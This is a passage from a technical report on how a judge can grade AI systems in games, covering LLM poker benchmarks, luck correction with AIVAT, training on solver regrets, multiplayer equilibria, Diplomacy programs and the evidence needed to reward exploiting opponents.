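Even that comparison assumes that the solver's probabilities are correct. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) presents a program that learned no-limit hold'em by a different method from GTO Wizard's and opens the betting differently. From the small blind, the seat that acts first, GTO Wizard's program never folds two cards of the same suit, and it folds unsuited cards much more often than the other program. One of the programs may be wrong, or the two may be near different equilibria. A judge who only marks disagreements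 with one program can't tell which explanation is right.

### Playing against a near-equilibrium program

In the GTO Wizard Benchmark, published in March 2026, language models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. Each model plays 5,000 hands, and both players start every hand with 200 big blinds. The model gets a text description of the cards and betting, along with instructions to maximize its expected value against an opponent that approximates a Nash equilibrium. It has no calculator or other tools.

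The table gives some of the results in big blinds per 100 hands. For comparison, Provost and colleagues put the win rate of strong professionals at around 5.

| Player | Raw result | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
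| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Always bets everything | −332.4 | −380.6 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.3's published score is −16 ± 3. The gaps between the top three models are too small to rank them with confidence. Provost and colleagues' summary table gives about twice the standard error for some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and one standard error for others, so its margins are not directly comparable. The improvement since GPT-4 is much larger than the margin of error. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a player who folds every hand.

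Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 mistakes suited hands for unsuited ones, or the reverse, about 2% of the time. GPT-4 once concluded from a board with three fives that both players held five of a kind, which is impossible with a standard deck.

### How AIVAT removes luck

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead in chips, but their scores are clearly negative after adjustment with AIVAT, the luck correction introduced earlier. For each chance event, AIVAT takes the average estimated value of all possible outcomes and subtracts the estimated value of the actual outcome.

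Suppose a player has a one-in-four chance of a helpful last card. The estimate is +80 if it comes and −20 if it doesn't, for an average of 5. The correction is 5 − 80 = −75 when the card comes and 5 + 20 = +25 when it doesn't. Over many hands the corrections average ¼ × (−75) + ¾ × 25 = 0. They would average 0 even if the estimates were badly wrong, because this depends only on the odds of the card, which are known. Bad estimates remove less of the luck but do not favour either player.

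AIVAT applies the same treatment to the random choices of a player whose strategy is known. It also replaces the hand that player held with an average over all the hands the player might have held, weighted by how likely the strategy was to play each hand as the player did. This is fair because the other player could not see those cards and would have acted the same way against any of them.

Only GTO Wizard AI's strategy is known in the benchmark, but this is enough to correct the scores for luck. GPT-5.4's raw result was +29.05. Averaging over the hands its opponent could have held lowers this to +5.52. GPT-5.4 also received favourable cards worth 9.59, and its opponent's random choices favoured it by 13.77. Subtracting both leaves −17.84. GPT-5.3 had poor cards, so the correction for them adds 11.36 to its score.

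When Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of no-limit hold'em, it reduced the standard deviation of a single hand's result from about 26 chips to about 8. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, which explains the tenfold reduction in hands mentioned earlier. AIVAT achieved this with crude estimates from a simplified game that did not distinguish between most card situations.

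One company supplies both the opponent and the scoring in the GTO Wizard Benchmark. Outsiders have to trust that the company finalized its estimates before seeing the data, a precaution that Kim and Sandholm showed is necessary.

### What a score against an equilibrium opponent leaves out

Provost and colleagues state that their benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it never exploits a model that bluffs too much or too little.

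The score still gives a lower bound on exploitability, because no opponent can win more from a strategy than a best response does. The players alternate seats, so the game value averages 0, and GPT-5.3's average loss of 16 means its exploitability is at least 16 big blinds per 100 hands, subject to sampling error. It could be many times higher. After an opponent's opening raise, GPT-5.3 raises again only with its best hands and calls with almost all the others, so an alert opponent can infer from the second raise that it has a strong hand. Provost and colleagues think language models are probably highly exploitable, because they choose the best action for the hand they hold and rarely randomize.

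They hope to add opponent modelling to the benchmark so that it can measure exploitability too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), for example, measured the exploitability of Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training attackers against successive versions of it. Out of a possible 2 units a round, the attackers won about 1 against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. As with the Go programs, the lower figure may be partly due to attackers that failed to learn.

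Training an attacker against a large language model would be expensive. GPT-5.5 costs about 30 cents a hand in *PokerSkill*, so a million practice hands would cost around $300,000. Testing a model on a small game would be much cheaper. Leduc hold'em has 288 decision situations by Li and Huang's count, so a judge could ask the model for its action 100 times in each, or 28,800 times in all, and then compute an approximate best response in milliseconds. This works only if the model does not change its play in response to earlier hands.

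Results against a fixed opponent can also fail to show progress. Late in training, the program in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* kept improving against its own earlier versions, while its results against the poker program Slumbot hardly changed.

Provost and colleagues work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker-training tools built around the program they use as the opponent, so the company benefits if the program looks unbeatable. They say its exploitability is close to zero, but their main evidence for its strength is that it beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. KataGo also had an excellent record against human professionals, yet it turned out to be exploitable. The program is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect its strategy for weaknesses.

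### Newer scores and what raises them

According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, none of the major language models it has tested has beaten the program. *PokerSkill*, from May 2026, reports the best available results for language models against it. GPT-5.5 scored −13.2 ± 2.5 with an ordinary prompt and −5.7 ± 2.1 with a set of rules written by expert players. The same rules improved Claude Opus 4.6's score from −20.4 to −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7's from −17.0 to −8.7, although the last figure has a standard error of 6.4.

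At each decision, ordinary code classifies the cards and the betting, using 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting patterns, then gives the model the relevant advice and a short list of reasonable actions. The model no longer has to work out whether it holds a pair, which removes one source of expected-value mistakes. The system doesn't use a solver during play, but its experts learned from solvers, and its tables for the opening round list how often to take each action with each hand.

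The system also played without a language model, always taking the first action its rules allowed. This version scored −13.2 ± 1.9, the same as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. An opponent who had read the rules could predict its choices, but GTO Wizard AI doesn't exploit that predictability. A player can therefore match one of the strongest tested models on this benchmark and still be predictable.

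Other recent rankings come from games between language models. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has each pair of models play 20,000 hands. It prompts the models to play equilibrium strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent, and it shows both players each other's cards after every hand. Such rankings belong to the exploitation standard because a model can rise by exploiting habits that other language models share. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts wins and losses in ten games, including poker, into ratings of each model relative to the others. These ratings do not measure how far any model is from equilibrium.

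### Training on a solver's regrets

A judge with a solver can also use it to train a model. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024. They built the reward from the solver's *regrets*. The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the solver's current strategy, and the cumulative regret R adds this up over the solver's rounds. The reward for action a is

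reward(a) = (R(a) − average R over the available actions) / (standard deviation of R over those actions)

If calling, raising and folding have cumulative regrets of 6, 0 and −6, the rewards are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Every action gets its own grade, so training does not require working out from a lost pot which decision was wrong.

But this reward doesn't train a model to mix, because for any fixed set of regrets, the model maximizes its reward by always taking the action with the highest regret. Dai and colleagues penalize the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, which preserves some randomness, but the reward gives it no incentive to bluff half the time.

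Before this stage, the model imitated about 5,000 solver actions, each with a written explanation. Imitation can teach a model how often to take each action. If the solver bets in half the examples of a situation, the model fits them best by betting half the time.

For comparison, another copy went through the same imitation stage and then played against itself, with rewards that depended only on who won the chips. Dai and colleagues tested every version against four conventional poker programs and several language models in 100-game matches. The table shows chips per match for Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, and then for Leduc hold'em. The last column gives the Leduc result against CFR+, a solver whose strategy approaches equilibrium.

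| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Kuhn, average | Leduc, average | Leduc, against CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poker training | −28.8 | −47.9 | −68.5 |
| Regret rewards only | +4.1 | −23.6 | −55.0 |
| Imitation, then self-play outcome rewards | +10.7 | −72.6 | −103.5 |
| Imitation, then regret rewards | +17.1 | −9.8 | −34.0 |

In Kuhn poker every kind of training helped. In Leduc hold'em, self-play left the model worse than it started, and imitation followed by regret rewards did best. But a hundred games is a very small sample. Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 3.5 chips a game between two equilibrium players in Leduc hold'em, and nearly 6 when one player was erratic. At 3.5 chips, chance alone moves a 100-game total by about 35 chips and an average over eight opponents by about 12. By this estimate, the gap between −9.8 and −72.6 is probably real, but the gap between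 −9.8 and −23.6 could easily be luck, so the table can't establish that imitation added anything to regret rewards in Leduc hold'em. The comparison also lacks a version trained by imitation alone, which would show whether self-play made the model worse.

Dai and colleagues compared the models by their winnings and did not report exploitability in these comparisons, although Leduc hold'em is small enough to calculate it exactly. The results therefore show that solver-based rewards can improve play against a particular set of opponents, but not how much the trained model could lose to an opponent who studied it.

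GPT-4.1-mini also graded the models' written reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc hold'em, the self-play version averaged 1.47 and the untrained model 1.16, even though the self-play version lost far more chips. Nearly all of its gain came from sounding more like a professional, since its grades for factual accuracy and for acting on its own reasoning hardly changed.

### When the system calls the solver

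Because training alone left the model far behind the solver, Dai and colleagues built ToolPoker, which lets the model call a solver during the game. The model first imitates examples of solver calls, then earns rewards for calling the solver properly and for choosing the solver's action.

ToolPoker won an average of 6.8 chips against the four conventional programs in Leduc hold'em and 45.0 in limit hold'em. The version with imitation and regret rewards lost an average of 40.5 and 77.6 against the same kinds of opponent. (Its figure of −9.8 is better because half of the opponents included in that figure were language models.) ToolPoker lost 3 chips to the solver CFR+ in Leduc hold'em and 5 to its neural-network counterpart in limit hold'em. Dai and colleagues attribute these losses to occasional errors in calling the tool. The same sampling problem applies, and the games are much smaller than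 no-limit hold'em.

This is a sensible way to play poker but a less impressive model for supervision, because the judge could have queried the solver directly. When the solver recommends a call and the model calls, the judge learns that the model can describe the position to the solver and copy its recommendation. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where the judge has no such source of answers, and good results with a solver are only weak evidence about what the model would do without one.

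Solver access would be more useful to a judge if the model learned something that lasted after the solver was removed. Regret training tests this, because the model plays without the solver, and the trained model still lost heavily to the conventional programs. That model was small and old, and a stronger one might learn more from the same rewards. A model could also learn to recognize which game a messy real situation resembles, what the players want and which moves they have, and then call a solver. A judge would find that skill valuable in a negotiation, but Dai and colleagues' experiments do not test it, because the software supplies the rules and every legal action.

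Sharing a solver also creates a risk of shared errors. If the solver works from the wrong rules or stops too early, a system that copies it will agree perfectly with a judge who consults it, and both will be wrong. In a game as small as Leduc hold'em, the judge can avoid this by computing a best response to the whole system, solver calls included. The judge needs the correct rules of the game for this check but doesn't have to trust the solver.

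## Games with many equilibria, many players or unknown payoffs

In a two-player zero-sum game, a judge can compare a strategy's worst-case result with the value of the game. Most negotiations aren't zero-sum, many strategic situations involve more than two parties, and outside parlour games somebody usually has to guess the payoffs. Each of these differences makes equilibrium play a weaker standard for grading.

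### Why separately chosen equilibria can clash

In a two-player zero-sum game, if the players choose their strategies from different equilibria, the two strategies still form an equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, one player's strategy guarantees at least the game value v*, and the other's concedes at most v*. The payoff is therefore exactly v*, and neither player can improve on it by switching.

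This argument fails when the players' interests overlap. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use a game in which two players each choose a or b. Both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing a is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing b. If one program has learned a by playing against itself and another has learned b, they get 0 when they meet, although each plays an equilibrium strategy.

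MacQueen and Wright define a strategy's *vulnerability* as its payoff with its training partners minus its worst payoff with new partners. A player who always chooses a has a vulnerability of 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible in this game. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has a vulnerability of 0.

*Equilibrium selection* means predicting or recommending one equilibrium among several. One approach, which *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) traces to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, has players treat options alike if the game gives no reason to distinguish them. Researchers have used this idea to train programs that must cooperate with partners they have never met. But only the labels distinguish a from b, so under this rule each player chooses at random, for an expected payoff of only ½. A judge has to know which convention the other player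 follows to recommend anything better.

### Heads or tails with three players

With three players, an equilibrium strategy can lose money even if the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same game at half the stakes.

If all three toss fair coins independently, each player is the odd one out a quarter of the time and loses 2. Half the time the player is in a majority of two and receives 1, and otherwise all three match. The average is ¼ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = 0. Always picking heads or always tails would also average 0 against two coin-tossers, so nobody gains by changing, and tossing coins is an equilibrium.

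Suppose the other two always pick heads. The coin-tosser pays 2 when it picks tails, which is half the time, and breaks even otherwise, so it loses an average of 1 a round. The other two may not have conspired; they may just share a habit. Each earns an average of half a unit a round and would do worse by switching to tails.

| Player's strategy | Others always pick heads | Others always pick tails | Others toss separate coins | Worst case |
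|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Always tails | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Fair coin | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The best payoff a player can guarantee is −1. But if the player knew the others' separate strategies in advance, the player could always get at least 0. The maximin and minimax payoffs therefore differ, so the judge has no single game value from which to measure exploitability.

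Ge and colleagues consider a more modest goal for symmetric games, which is for a player to get an equal share of the total payoff (0 here). They prove that no strategy can secure even this in the worst case unless all the opponents use the same strategy and are limited in how they adapt. The player also has to model the opponents, because a program that ignores them and happens to learn heads will fail against two players who always pick tails.

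Real games can have far more equilibria. In three-player Kuhn poker, researchers have found an infinite family of them with 21 adjustable parameters. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes a program that plays the member of this family with the best worst-case payoff, assuming that the other players also choose from the family. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) describes a program that starts with an equilibrium strategy, estimates how each opponent plays in each seat, and then switches to a best response. This program won significantly more against a varied group of opponents than exact equilibrium strategies did.

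### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, and a unit can support another player's attack only if its order matches that attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so allies have to arrive at the same plan independently.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among a small set of promising actions, then trains its neural networks on the result. In a two-player version of the game, it scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction to reduce random variation. An attacker trained against DORA still won 90.5% of games, so even in the two-player version its play was far from equilibrium.

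In the seven-player game, a player's score is the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would average about 14.3% each. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against programs built from human games. One was DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 such games in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019). Another was SearchBot, a stronger program that also looks ahead. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version of DORA that started from human play.

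| Single player | Six copies of the opponent | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Version started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Version started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA could beat the weaker imitation of human play but did slightly worse than average against SearchBot. When two DORA runs that differed only in random seed played each other, a single copy of either run did badly against six copies of the other. Because this happened in both directions, a difference in skill can't easily explain it. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs found different, incompatible equilibria. This is plausible, but they did not measure how close either run was to an equilibrium of the seven-player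 game.

A later program, Diplodocus, keeps self-play close to human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, changed the quantity that each player maximizes during training to

expected payoff − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's strategy, τ is a strategy trained to imitate humans, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much π differs from τ. A larger λ penalises departures from human play more heavily. Diplodocus models other players with a range of λ values but chooses its own moves with a low one. It therefore predicts more or less human behaviour from others but can itself play better than humans do.

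Bakhtin and colleagues then held a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had six humans and one program, all anonymous, and each of four programs played 50 games. One of the programs, BRBot, approximates a best response to a model that imitates human play. The ranks in the table are among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The last column comes from a separate test against a mixture of programs.

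| Program | Score against humans | Rank | Score against programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 28% ± 1% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 13% ± 1% |

All three programs that used human data outscored DORA by a wide margin. The reported error margins are standard errors, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But in the test against programs, Diplodocus beat BRBot easily. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot learned to exploit blunders that the model imitating human play makes more often than real people do. If so, a judge who trains a system against a flawed model of people will teach it to exploit that model's flaws.

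### Why self-play worked in six-player poker

Pluribus also learned without any human data, but it did well against humans. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how Pluribus computed a basic strategy for six-player no-limit hold'em by self-play in eight days, at a cost of about $144. During play, it searches for better responses to the current situation, but it doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits.

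Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, took turns playing against Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. After adjustment for luck, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Both results are statistically significant, but the first only by a one-sided test.

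Brown and Sandholm had no proof that their method would reach an equilibrium with six players, and they doubted that reaching one was the right goal. In their example, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player follows a different one, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans consistently. By this report's definitions, they graded Pluribus by the exploitation standard, though it was not designed to exploit anyone.

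MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation of why self-play works in poker. Some games with many players are nearly a sum of two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players. If an equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium of each two-player game, a strategy learned by self-play can't do much worse against new opponents than it did in training. Their experiments with Leduc hold'em suggest that self-play in multiplayer poker finds strategies in a part of the game with roughly this structure. These experiments are weaker evidence for full six-player hold'em, which is a vastly larger game.

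They also show why the condition on pairs is necessary. Suppose player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. If player 0 relaxes and the other two attack each other, everyone gets 0. Neither attacker gains by turning on player 0 alone, because the damage from the other attacker cancels the gain. This is an equilibrium, but if both attackers turn on player 0, player 0 takes the full damage from each. Diplomacy players are always at risk of such a joint attack, and they cannot win without help from others. Poker's rules forbid players to cooperate against another player.

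### When the written game is wrong

A certificate that bounds a strategy's exploitability applies only to the game as modeled. In poker, the model matches the real game, but for a negotiation or a network, the modeler has to guess which actions are possible and what each outcome is worth.

Suppose a defender can guard one of two servers, and an attack succeeds only on the unguarded one. The designer estimates that a successful attack would cause a loss of 30 on server A and 10 on server B. Guarding A three quarters of the time limits the average loss to 7.5 whichever server the attacker chooses. This is the equilibrium strategy, so its exploitability is 0. But if the loss on B would really be 30, an attacker who targets B causes an average loss of 22.5, whereas guarding each server half the time would have limited it to 15. The strategy's real exploitability is therefore 7.5, although the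 calculated value of 0 is correct for the estimated losses.

A judge can allow for errors in the written payoffs. If every payoff in the written game is within δ of the true one, a strategy with exploitability at most ε in the written game has true exploitability of at most ε + 2δ, because the errors can lower the strategy's guaranteed payoff by at most δ and raise the game value by at most δ. But no such bound covers an action the designer left out. For example, if the network has a third server worth 20 that nobody listed, an attacker can take it every time.

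Errors about the attacker's goals do less harm. The defender's guarantee depends only on the defender's own losses and on what the attacker can do, so it still holds if the attacker has a goal other than causing damage, though the strategy may then be more cautious than necessary.

Pluribus faces a milder version of the missing-action problem. It considers at most 14 bet sizes at each decision, while its opponents can bet any whole-dollar amount within the limits. If it has prepared for bets of $100 and $200 and somebody bets $150, it generally searches for a new response during the game. It can do this because it has the full rules of poker. A bargaining system that has prepared only for offers on price can't compute a response to a demand about delivery dates unless somebody has specified what delivery is worth.

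### Grading by the guaranteed payoff

One response to these problems is to drop equilibrium and grade a strategy by its *maximin* payoff, the amount it guarantees whatever everyone else does. The judge then needs to know only the system's own payoffs and each player's available actions, and doesn't have to choose among equilibria.

Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, object that maximin grading assumes everyone else is colluding against the player, which can make strategies far too pessimistic. In the three-player game above, tossing a coin gets the best possible maximin grade, so a player who keeps tossing it has a perfect score even while the other two, who habitually play heads, take 1 a round.

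The maximin grade is even less useful in bargaining. Suppose two parties can split 100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. Either party can refuse every offer, so no strategy guarantees more than 0. Every strategy that never accepts a loss therefore gets a grade of 0, whether it bargains well or never makes an acceptable offer.

### Correlated equilibrium

Another reply is to let the players coordinate. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player their own part of it. No player can gain by disobeying as long as the others obey. Traffic lights work roughly this way. In the game of matching a or b, a mediator could toss a coin and tell both players a or both players b. Each would then get 1, compared with ½ on average if they tossed separate coins.

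In games where everyone acts once, computers can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium may be much harder. Morrill and colleagues note that this advantage disappears in games with many successive decisions, where the number of complete strategies grows exponentially. Having many different equilibria also remains a problem.

A system also loses the benefit if it meets players who don't share its mediator. Programs that train together can coordinate through their common history, but MacQueen and Wright point out that new partners lack that history. In the three-player game, all three can safely follow one shared coin, since their choices will always match. But a player who can't see the coin the other two are following loses 1 a round on average with any strategy. A judge who approves the equilibrium still doesn't know how the system will do without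 the shared signal.

### Regret over the play that occurred

Morrill and colleagues propose to grade a player by *hindsight rationality*, which compares the player's results with what other choices would have earned against the play that actually occurred. In the simplest version, the judge compares the player with the best single strategy σ′. If the player used σₜ in round t and the others used τₜ, the average regret over T rounds is

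max over σ′ of (1/T) × Σ [u(σ′, τₜ) − u(σₜ, τₜ)]

A player is rational in hindsight if this quantity is zero or less. A learning method is called *no-regret* if any positive average regret shrinks towards zero as play continues. In the three-player game, a coin-tosser facing two players who always pick heads averages −1, but would have averaged 0 by always picking heads too. The regret is 1 a round, so the judge correctly marks the player down. A no-regret learner facing the same two opponents would shift to heads.

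This standard agrees with the equilibrium standard in two-player zero-sum games, where the equilibrium standard works best. If two no-regret learners play such a game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. In other games, the learners' joint play approaches a form of correlated equilibrium, but each player's own regret guarantee doesn't depend on the others being rational.

The grade depends on which alternatives the judge considers. If the other two players both pick heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds, every fixed strategy averages −1. The coin-tosser then has no regret against fixed strategies, although a player who noticed the pattern would lose nothing. According to *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2021), the choice of alternatives also affects how hard the standard is to meet.

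Morrill and colleagues give an example in which the judge changes only one decision at a time. A player chooses In or Out, and Out ends the game with a payoff of 0. After In, the player chooses again, and choosing In twice gives a payoff of 1. If the player plans to choose Out both times, changing either decision alone gains nothing, so the judge finds no regret, even though changing both would gain 1. Morrill and colleagues say that standard policy-gradient training, a common way to train neural networks on rewards, implicitly makes this one-decision comparison. They also prove that none of the efficiently computable versions of the comparison they study covers all the others.

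To calculate regret, the judge needs a record of what the others did and, in a game like poker, the cards they held. The formula also assumes that they would have acted the same way if the player had acted differently. Suppose two parties deal with each other 100 times. Each gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, and a party that cheats a cooperating partner gets 5. If both always cooperate, the formula gives each party a regret of 2 points a round, because cheating would have scored 5 every time against the recorded play. But if the partner would have responded to the first cheating by cheating from then on, constant cheating would have averaged only (5 + 99 × 1)/100 = 1.04 points a round, much less than the 3 from cooperating. The judge could avoid this mistake by treating all 100 rounds as one game, but would then need to know how the partner would have responded to cheating,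 which the record doesn't show.

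## What a judge must know to reward exploitation

Under the exploitation standard, the judge always needs to know the opponent's full strategy, because a strategy's payoff against that opponent depends on all of it. A record of play, like that record of 100 rounds, shows only what the opponent did in the situations that came up.

### The case for exploiting opponents

Supporters of rewarding exploitation argue that a rational player maximises expected payoff, given what it believes others will do, and that real opponents do not play equilibrium strategies. They conclude that a rational player will respond to how its opponents actually play, and that equilibrium play gives up payoff the player could have had.

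The second premise is hard to dispute, since even the best language models lose to a near-equilibrium poker program. The first premise is the usual definition of rationality in decision theory, but it concerns the payoff a player expects, which may differ from the payoff in the conclusion, the one the player gets. In the bluffing game with antes of 50, a bettor who believes the opponent folds 60% of the time will bluff with every losing hand and expect to win 30 a hand. If the opponent really folds 40% of the time, the bettor wins only 20, less than the 25 that the equilibrium strategy earns against anyone. The argument therefore needs a third premise, that the player's beliefs are accurate enough to improve on equilibrium play.

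### Where beliefs about an opponent come from

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, worked out what happens to game theory if probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. As Levi (1998) explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they held that players should maximise expected utility given their own probabilities for the other players' moves, and that no standard of rationality dictates how to arrive at those probabilities. They treated it as an empirical question whether the opponent is rational or thinks the player is.

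Kadane and Larkey argue that, on this view, it matters little whether a game has two players or many, or whether it is zero-sum. Their approach is therefore attractive for negotiations and multiplayer games, where equilibrium play is a weak standard.

In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1982) replied that they were throwing away important information: that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In the bluffing game, for example, a bettor who expects the opponent to fold 60% of the time should always bluff. But a rational opponent who can work this out will call every bet, so the bettor's belief is wrong. Only the equilibrium folding rate of 50% is consistent with this reasoning. Harsanyi added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality from each other.

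His own approach also requires knowledge. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes the equilibrium he proposed for players who are unsure of each other's characteristics. The players' beliefs must be consistent with each other, as if each player had been drawn at random from a population whose proportions everyone knows. In a negotiation, for instance, both sides would have to know what share of buyers are desperate.

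Banks, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, quotes a related objection from the game theorist Roger Myerson. To predict an opponent, a player imagines being in the opponent's position, where the best choice depends on what the opponent expects the player to do. But what an intelligent opponent would expect the player to do is the problem the player started with. Myerson concluded that the player may have to solve everyone's decision problem at once, as game theorists do. Banks instead proposes modeling how the opponent makes decisions. If the player can't tell whether the opponent follows a habit, looks for an equilibrium or reasons a step or two ahead, the player can assign each possibility a probability.

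Players can act only on their own beliefs, but a judge can ask whether those beliefs are true. A judge who accepts the system's beliefs without checking them will approve any bluff by a system that believes its opponent is timid. If the judge uses different beliefs, they need evidence, because Kadane and Larkey are right that the opponent's behaviour is an empirical matter.

### What the judge has to find out

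*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) notes that a decision-maker usually doesn't know an opponent's goals, resources or estimates of the odds, but says a Bayesian should be comfortable assigning probabilities to them. A judge has more reason to be wary, because its guesses determine what the system learns.

In one of Banks's examples, Daphne and Apollo submit sealed bids for a rare book. Daphne thinks Apollo values the book at between $140 and $200, most likely around $170. She calculates from her assumptions about his beliefs that he will bid 90% of his value. Suppose the book is worth $180 to her. A bid of $158 then has an expected profit of about $14.70, against $11.50 for a bid of $167. But if Apollo bids his full value, the expected profits are about $4.00 and $5.30, so the higher bid is better. Two judges who agree about what the book is worth to Apollo could therefore reward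 different bids because they disagree about how he decides what to bid.

The judge also needs to know how the opponent would act in situations that rarely or never arise. If a poker program never makes very large bets, its record contains no opponent replies to them, so the judge can't tell whether such a bet would have been profitable. Caen and colleagues dealt with this by having their program, StratFormer, act at random 15% of the time while it learned to predict its opponents, but few companies would let a system negotiate that way with real customers.

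Hidden information can distort even a long record. Suppose an opponent raises equally often with strong and weak hands but folds the weak ones whenever another player re-raises. The other players see only the strong hands, so a judge who relies on the hands shown would conclude that this opponent never bluffs.

Finally, the judge has to know whether the opponent will adapt. Always playing paper against someone who favours rock, for example, works only until that opponent notices.

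A judge's mistakes about the opponent lead to mistakes in the grade. In the earlier example of a pot-sized bluff, a judge who believes the opponent folds 60% of the time, when the true figure is 40%, records a gain of 20 instead of a loss of 20. Training on that grade would teach the system to keep making a losing bet. A judge can easily make this mistake from a short record, because an opponent who folds 40% of the time has about a one in six chance of folding to at least six of ten bets.

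### How many rounds it takes

Suppose the judge wants to distinguish a player who chooses rock 40% of the time from one who chooses it one third of the time. The difference is about 0.067. With 95% confidence, the margin of error after n rounds is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the probability of rock. Setting this equal to 0.067 gives n ≈ 192 for p = 1/3 and n ≈ 207 for p = 0.4, or about 200 rounds. Even then, the judge would detect the 40% player only about half the time, because the observed share of rock is as likely to fall below 40% as above it. Detecting such a player four times out of five takes about 400 rounds.

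If this player chooses paper and scissors equally often, always playing paper gains just 0.1 a round. A habit half as strong would be worth half as much and take four times as many rounds to detect. In poker, the judge would need enough observations of each separate situation. If a situation comes up once in a hundred hands, 200 observations take 20,000 hands.

A player can profit from much weaker evidence if the opponent never changes. Suppose a bettor in the bluffing game watches the opponent face ten bets. The bettor then always bluffs if the opponent folded more than five times, never bluffs if the opponent folded fewer than five times, and plays the equilibrium strategy if the opponent folded exactly five times. Against an opponent who folds 40% of the time, this rule leads the bettor to never bluff, the right adjustment, 63% of the time and to always bluff, the wrong one, 17% of the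 time. Never bluffing earns 5 a hand more than equilibrium play and always bluffing earns 5 less, so the rule gains about 2.3 a hand on average.

A player doesn't need 95% confidence to exploit an opponent, although a judge may want it before declaring that the opponent has a particular weakness. When opponents have stable habits, there is a good case for exploiting them even with little data.

### When the weakness is a trap

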